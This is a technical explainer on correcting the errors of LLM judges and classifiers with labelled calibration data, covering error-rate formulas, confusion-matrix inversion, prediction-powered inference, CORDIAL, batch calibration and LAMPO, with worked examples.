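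The examples must not come from the test items, but their grades should come from the same annotators as the test grades, or at least follow the same scoring rules. Otherwise, the examples may teach the model one group's standard while the study measures it against another's. If the annotators are the same, a model can also agree with them more closely by picking up their habits, including their leniency. That is useful for reproducing their grades, but it isn't evidence that the model judges quality better.

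Finally, researchers need to test enough poor items and report the full confusion matrix for every prompt. The clock study had 97 true 0s, which were too few to tell whether a rise from 35% to 41% was real. Several hundred would have been better. Labels for that many poor items are expensive, and a researcher who has them could also use them in a calibration set to correct the ratings afterwards.

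## Using labelled examples to correct ratings after the model has answered

A researcher with 200 labelled items can keep them out of the prompt, have the model grade all 200, and count how often it makes each kind of error. The researcher can then use these error rates to correct the model's grades for other items. Labelled items used this way are called a calibration set.

### Correcting the share of good items

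Take a judge that accepts a share $q_1$ of good answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of bad ones. If the true share of good answers is $\theta$, Collot and colleagues' formula gives the share that the judge accepts:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues recommend this formula, which comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. With $q_0 = 0.7$ and $q_1 = 0.9$, it corrects a raw rate of 0.60 to (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, or 0.50. To check this, suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are good. The judge then accepts 450 good answers and 150 bad ones, which gives the raw rate of 0.60.

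The denominator is the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad answers, here 90% minus 30%. The smaller the gap, the more the division magnifies any error in the raw rate. If a judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, the gap is zero and its results can't be corrected.

The researcher also has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, which adds uncertainty. With 100 good and 100 bad answers in the calibration set and 1,000 new answers, the 95% margin on the corrected share is about ±10 percentage points. Labelling 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would give about ±7. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can be more precise than human labelling alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of chatbot responses that people had compared, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate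 enough on an easier benchmark.

The correction is more useful when the labels already exist. One calibration set can serve many samples, even if their shares of good answers differ, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the bad answers in a new sample are subtler, and the judge rejects only half of them. If half of the answers are good, the judge accepts 70%, and the formula corrects this to 67% when the true share is 50%. The confidence interval doesn't include this error, because it accounts only for the limited sample sizes. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, which would help if length caused the change.

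### Several judges at once

The same equation applies to any number of judges. In Jain and colleagues' study, 14 judges each wrote feedback and then judged the feedback from all 14. The researchers used the resulting 196 acceptance rates to estimate 42 unknowns: the share of valid comments from each writer, and two error rates for each judge.

The acceptance rates alone weren't enough to estimate a writer's share of valid comments, because lenient judges and good feedback both produce high rates. Without human labels, the worst estimate was off by 15.8 percentage points. When Jain and colleagues anchored the estimates with human labels for five of the writers, this error fell to 1.2 points.

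That result is less impressive than it looks. Only six writers had human labels, so each test used five to predict the sixth. Most of the six had similar shares of valid comments, so predicting each writer's share as the mean of the other five would miss by only 2.3 points on average.

The method also needs every judge to grade every writer's feedback, and it assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for all writers. If a new model makes mistakes that the judges rarely notice, its feedback will seem better than it is.

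### Three or more grades

With more grades, the confusion matrix takes the place of $q_0$ and $q_1$. Suppose the invented model from earlier labels a new set of 1,000 reviews 140 negative, 155 neutral and 705 positive. The true shares $t$ must satisfy:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.140 \\ 0.155 \\ 0.705 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.05 & 0.01 \\ 0.15 & 0.35 & 0.04 \\ 0.25 & 0.60 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} t_{\text{neg}} \\ t_{\text{neu}} \\ t_{\text{pos}} \end{pmatrix}$$

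Each column of the square matrix is one row of the confusion matrix. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the square matrix gives 20% negative, 30% neutral and 50% positive.

This corrects the totals but not the individual grades. The model labelled 205 too many reviews positive, but the calculation doesn't show which reviews it mislabelled. Of the 705 it labelled positive, 475 are positive, 180 neutral and 50 negative, so "positive" remains the best guess for each. A company can use the corrected totals to find out how many customers are unhappy, but not to identify those customers and reply to them.

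The neutral estimate is also sensitive to small changes, because the model labels so few neutral reviews correctly. If it had labelled one more review neutral instead of positive, the estimate would rise by 3.3 reviews. With only 30 labelled neutral reviews in the calibration set, the measured row could easily be 5/45/50 (negative, neutral, positive) instead of 5/35/60, which would lower the neutral estimate from 30% to 23%. The calculation can even produce a share below zero, which is a sign that the calibration set is too small or that the error rates have changed.

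Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the ends of a six-grade scale. It graded 1,000 invented papers, and they estimated its confusion matrix from 200 labelled ones. Over ten runs, the raw count for "weak accept" averaged 312 and the corrected count averaged 265, compared with a true count of 250. For "weak reject", the raw count averaged 22 too high and the corrected count 20 too low. The corrected counts also varied much more between runs. For "weak reject", the standard deviation was about 37, compared with 11 for the raw count. A six-grade matrix has 30 rates to estimate, so Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades or assuming that the judge is never off by more than one or two grades.

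### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not need the matrix. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) says it combines a small set of human labels with a large set of model labels. The researcher averages the model's grades over the large set, then subtracts the model's mean signed error on the small set. If the model's average grade is 4.1 and its mean signed error is +0.4, the corrected average is 3.7.

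PPI needs a calibration set that resembles the items being rated. For the judge with $q_0 = 0.7$ and $q_1 = 0.9$, suppose half of the new answers are good but only a quarter of the calibration answers are. The judge accepts 45% of the calibration answers, which is 20 points too many. It accepts 60% of the new answers, so subtracting 20 points gives 40%, when the true rate is 50%. The first formula would still give 50%.

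If the researcher labels a random sample of the new answers instead, the two sets match and PPI is reliable even if the judge's error rates have changed. It is also more precise. This table compares the methods for 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled answers, half of them good, using the variance formulas from Lee and colleagues and from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

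| Method | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.9 |
| Error-rate formula | ±10.3 |
| PPI | ±6.8 |
| PPI with a weight on the judge's grades | ±5.7 |

The last row is a refinement called PPI++, which gives the judge's grades less weight when they agree poorly with people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for its benefit:

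$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

Here $N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of labelled items, $N$ is the total number of items and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels. The judge in the table has a $\rho^2$ of 0.375, so its 200 labels are worth about 291. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and at least 30 labels for each system being compared, and advises against using a judge whose $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. The researcher must choose the labelled items at random and can't use them to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on the rest.

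Standard PPI also fails when the labels and the final measure apply to different units. For example, search engineers often measure the share of relevant results among the first few for each query, but people label single documents. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation* avoids this problem by reformulating the outputs.

### High agreement doesn't make correction unnecessary

Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then analyse its raw grades. Arawjo uses synthetic data to show how this can go wrong. In the example, a judge scores two versions of a feedback tool out of 25. The second version is 1.5 points better, but it writes shorter feedback and the judge scores longer feedback higher, so the raw grades put the second version 0.08 points behind. Most researchers would trust this judge because its agreement with human labels is 0.83,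 where 1 is perfect. PPI with 15 labelled items per version puts the second version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

Arawjo also simulated many comparisons between systems of equal quality. A sound statistical test should wrongly find a difference in about 5% of them. For tests on a judge's raw ordinal ratings, the rate of false findings was highest when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to about 5% only above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement lowered the rate, but at a kappa of 0.81 the tests still found false differences in about 37% of comparisons.

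Better agreement can be riskier, probably because a judge with little random error makes even a small bias statistically detectable. If the judge overrates both systems equally, the bias cancels out, but if it favours one, the test will show a difference that isn't there. Arawjo built these biases into the simulated judges, so the results show that high agreement can hide bias, but not how often this happens with real judges.

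### Correcting individual grades with an offset

Some corrections do change the grades of individual items, and the simplest is to add a constant to every grade. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* recommends estimating this offset from a small set of labelled essays, though it doesn't test the corrected scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored the grammar of English learners' essays 1.04 points too low on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its mean absolute error was 1.06, so almost all of its errors were in the same direction and adding a point would remove much of the error. When it scored the content of another set of essays, its mean absolute error was 0.72 but its mean signed error was only +0.02, so an offset would do almost nothing.

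The median number of essays needed to detect an offset was five or ten, depending on the dataset. One case needed 1,460, but the offset was only about −0.05 points, too small to matter much. The low numbers are probably underestimates, because the procedure added five essays at a time until its confidence interval excluded zero, and checking repeatedly makes a false detection more likely. It also used bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the same data many times. Arawjo found that these are usually too narrow with fewer than 100 items.

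### CORDIAL

Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, correct the probabilities that a model gives to each grade. Write $q(y)$ for the model's probability of grade $y$ and $\pi(z)$ for the share of grade $z$ among the labelled items. One form of the corrected probability is:

$$\hat{p}(z) = \rho \sum_y q(y)\, G(z \mid sy + d) + (1-\rho)\,\pi(z) \qquad G(z \mid c) \propto e^{-\kappa(z-c)^2}$$

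The function $G$ spreads probability around a centre $c$. The method has five parameters:

- **Temperature** softens the model's probabilities before the correction. Without it, the top grade had an average probability of 92% to 96%.
- **Offset** ($d$) moves every grade up or down.
- **Gain** ($s$) stretches a scale that the model has compressed, or shrinks one that it has exaggerated.
- **Concentration** ($\kappa$) sets how tightly the corrected probability gathers around the new centre.
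- **Strength** ($\rho$, here not a correlation) sets how much the result depends on the model and how much on the overall mix of labels.

A model that consistently rates too high or too low needs the offset. Suppose 60% of reviews have five stars, and the model gives a five-star review a 100% probability of having four. A correction with only a strength parameter mixes the model's answer with the overall shares. At a strength of 0.5, it gives five stars a probability of 30%. Ignoring the model would give 60%, so any weight on the model's answer makes the result worse. Temperature can't help either, because it never changes which grade is most probable. With an offset of +1, a concentration of 2 and a strength of 0.9, the probability of five stars rises to 85%.

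Wang and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews from three product categories and on transcripts of video clips. Their main model was Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. It rated the Amazon reviews too low and the clips too far from neutral. The Amazon labels are the reviewers' own stars, so, as with the baseball fans, part of the gap between the labels and the model's ratings may not be the model's error.

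The study measures success by log loss, the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct grade. Lower is better, and confident errors cost the most. With 20 labelled items, the results were:

| Items | No correction | Temperature only | CORDIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music reviews | 1.34 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Beauty reviews | 2.05 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Software reviews | 2.09 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
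| Video clips | 5.81 | 1.68 | 1.33 |

Adjusting the temperature alone produced about three quarters or more of the improvement, so overconfidence was a bigger problem than directional bias. The full method, which also combines several simpler corrections, did better than temperature adjustment alone in every case.

Five parameters can't describe every error. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, mostly erred on survey answers meant to express a 2, and no single offset and gain would fix those errors without changing the other grades. Dirichlet calibration can treat each grade separately, but it needs 30 parameters for five grades. It needed 500 to 2,000 labels, depending on the dataset, to clearly outperform CORDIAL.

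### The same labels in the prompt

Wang and colleagues also put the same 20 to 100 labelled items in Qwen's prompt as demonstrations. Accuracy ranged from 0.06 below CORDIAL's to 0.02 above it, but log loss was 2.3 to 3.3 times as high. Demonstrations were therefore almost as good as the correction for choosing a grade, but much worse for judging how far to trust it. Using temperature to make these probabilities less extreme might have removed much of the difference in log loss, given how much it helped elsewhere.

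The two approaches can also work together. Lin and You multiplied each class's probability by a weight, chosen with labelled items to raise accuracy and make it more even across classes. The table shows averages for Llama 2 13B over seven tasks, before and after this correction. The gap is the average difference in recall between two classes, in percentage points:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap |
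|---|---|---|
| One | 59.4% / 69.2% | 40.5 / 14.3 |
| Five, chosen at random | 63.9% / 71.9% | 39.2 / 10.3 |
| One per class | 61.9% / 70.7% | 25.6 / 7.5 |

Using five random demonstrations instead of one barely changed the gap, while using one per class reduced it noticeably. The correction reduced the gap more in every row, and using both reduced it most. However, the correction used far more labels, about 950 to 9,500 per task. With only 10 labels, it reduced the gap by 9% to 72%, depending on the task.

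Evening out the classes can also lower accuracy. On a set of medical questions with three possible answers, the correction cut the gap from 52.2 to 9.6 points after five demonstrations, but accuracy fell from 70.4% to 59.9%.

### Corrections that need no labels

Contextual calibration, which uses an "N/A" input to estimate the model's prior for each label, needs the model's probabilities but no labelled items beyond any demonstrations already in the prompt. Qin and colleagues object to using it on scales with a neutral class, and their results on two tasks support the objection. With Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model from 2022, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 50.5% on tweets and from 76.3% to 71.9% on laptop reviews. Accuracy rose from 33.1% to 53.4% on film reviews with five classes, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to the method choosing only among the permitted labels, which avoids the errors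 the model made when it wrote its own answer.

*Batch Calibration* replaces "N/A" with a batch of real items. It averages each label's probability over the batch and treats those averages as the model's bias. This can treat a real imbalance in the batch as bias. Suppose 80% of the reviews in a batch are positive, 10% neutral and 10% negative, and an unbiased model's average probabilities match those shares. If the model gives a review probabilities of 60% positive, 30% neutral and 10% negative, dividing by the averages gives 0.75, 3 and 1, so the label changes from positive to neutral.

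In Wang and colleagues' tests, batch calibration didn't lower Qwen's log loss. Lin and You's correction, which uses labels, was more accurate than batch calibration and left a smaller gap between classes. Without reference labels, there is no way to tell whether a model often predicts "positive" because it is lenient or because the reviews are good.

### Comparing each item with scored examples

LAMPO, Qin and colleagues' method, shows the model the new item and one scored example and asks which is more positive, rather than asking for a grade. It asks twice, with the order swapped, and counts conflicting answers as a tie. The new item gets the example's grade if they tie, one point more if the model judged it more positive, and one point less if the model judged it less positive.

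Suppose the grades are 0, 1 and 2, with five examples of each, and a review scores 2 points for beating an example, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A neutral review should beat the negative examples (5 × 2), tie with the neutral ones (5 × 1) and lose to the positive ones (5 × 0), for a total of 15. A negative review should total 5 and a positive one 25, so the natural cut-offs are 10 and 20. Qin and colleagues then adjust the cut-offs so that a set of model-written texts is spread evenly over the grades.

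This avoids any preference for a particular label, because the prompt never includes the grades. General leniency should also largely cancel out, since it affects both texts in a comparison. With PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, LAMPO reached an F1 of 68.9 on hate speech, compared with 48.8 when the prompt contained five demonstrations per class. The gains on sentiment were much smaller, from 65.1% to 66.9% accuracy on tweets and from 54.8% to 55.4% on film reviews.

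LAMPO needs few labels and no access to probabilities, but 15 examples require 30 model calls per item. It also depends on the model's ability to compare texts. On the film reviews, Flan-T5-XXL reached 38.7% with LAMPO, compared with 53.4% with contextual calibration. A similar method lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy, as the previous section described.

### Items that received the same grade

A correction that uses only the model's final grades must treat all items with the same grade alike, so it cannot separate correct grades from incorrect ones. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash rated 61 "very satisfied". Only 19 of those ratings were correct, and 27 should have been "somewhat satisfied".

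The most accurate rule would change all 61 top grades to "somewhat satisfied" and lower the 8 conversations that Gemini had rated "somewhat satisfied" by one grade. This would raise the number of correct grades from 42 to 58, but no conversation would receive the top grade, so all 19 that deserved it would be graded incorrectly. More labels would make the rule more reliable, but they wouldn't help it distinguish those 19 from the other 42.

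The model's probabilities can sometimes separate such items. Llama 2 13B labelled most technology stories "business", but it still gave many of them a higher probability of "technology" than it gave real business stories. Lin and You's weights used this difference to raise the number of correctly labelled technology stories from 235 to 1,040 out of 1,240. The number of correctly labelled business stories fell by less, from 1,167 to 1,028 out of 1,204.

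Probabilities are less useful when they are nearly the same for right and wrong grades, as Gemma 3 4B's were on search relevance. To tell which passages were graded wrongly, a researcher would need new information about each one, for example from a different prompt, a comparison with another passage or a human reader.
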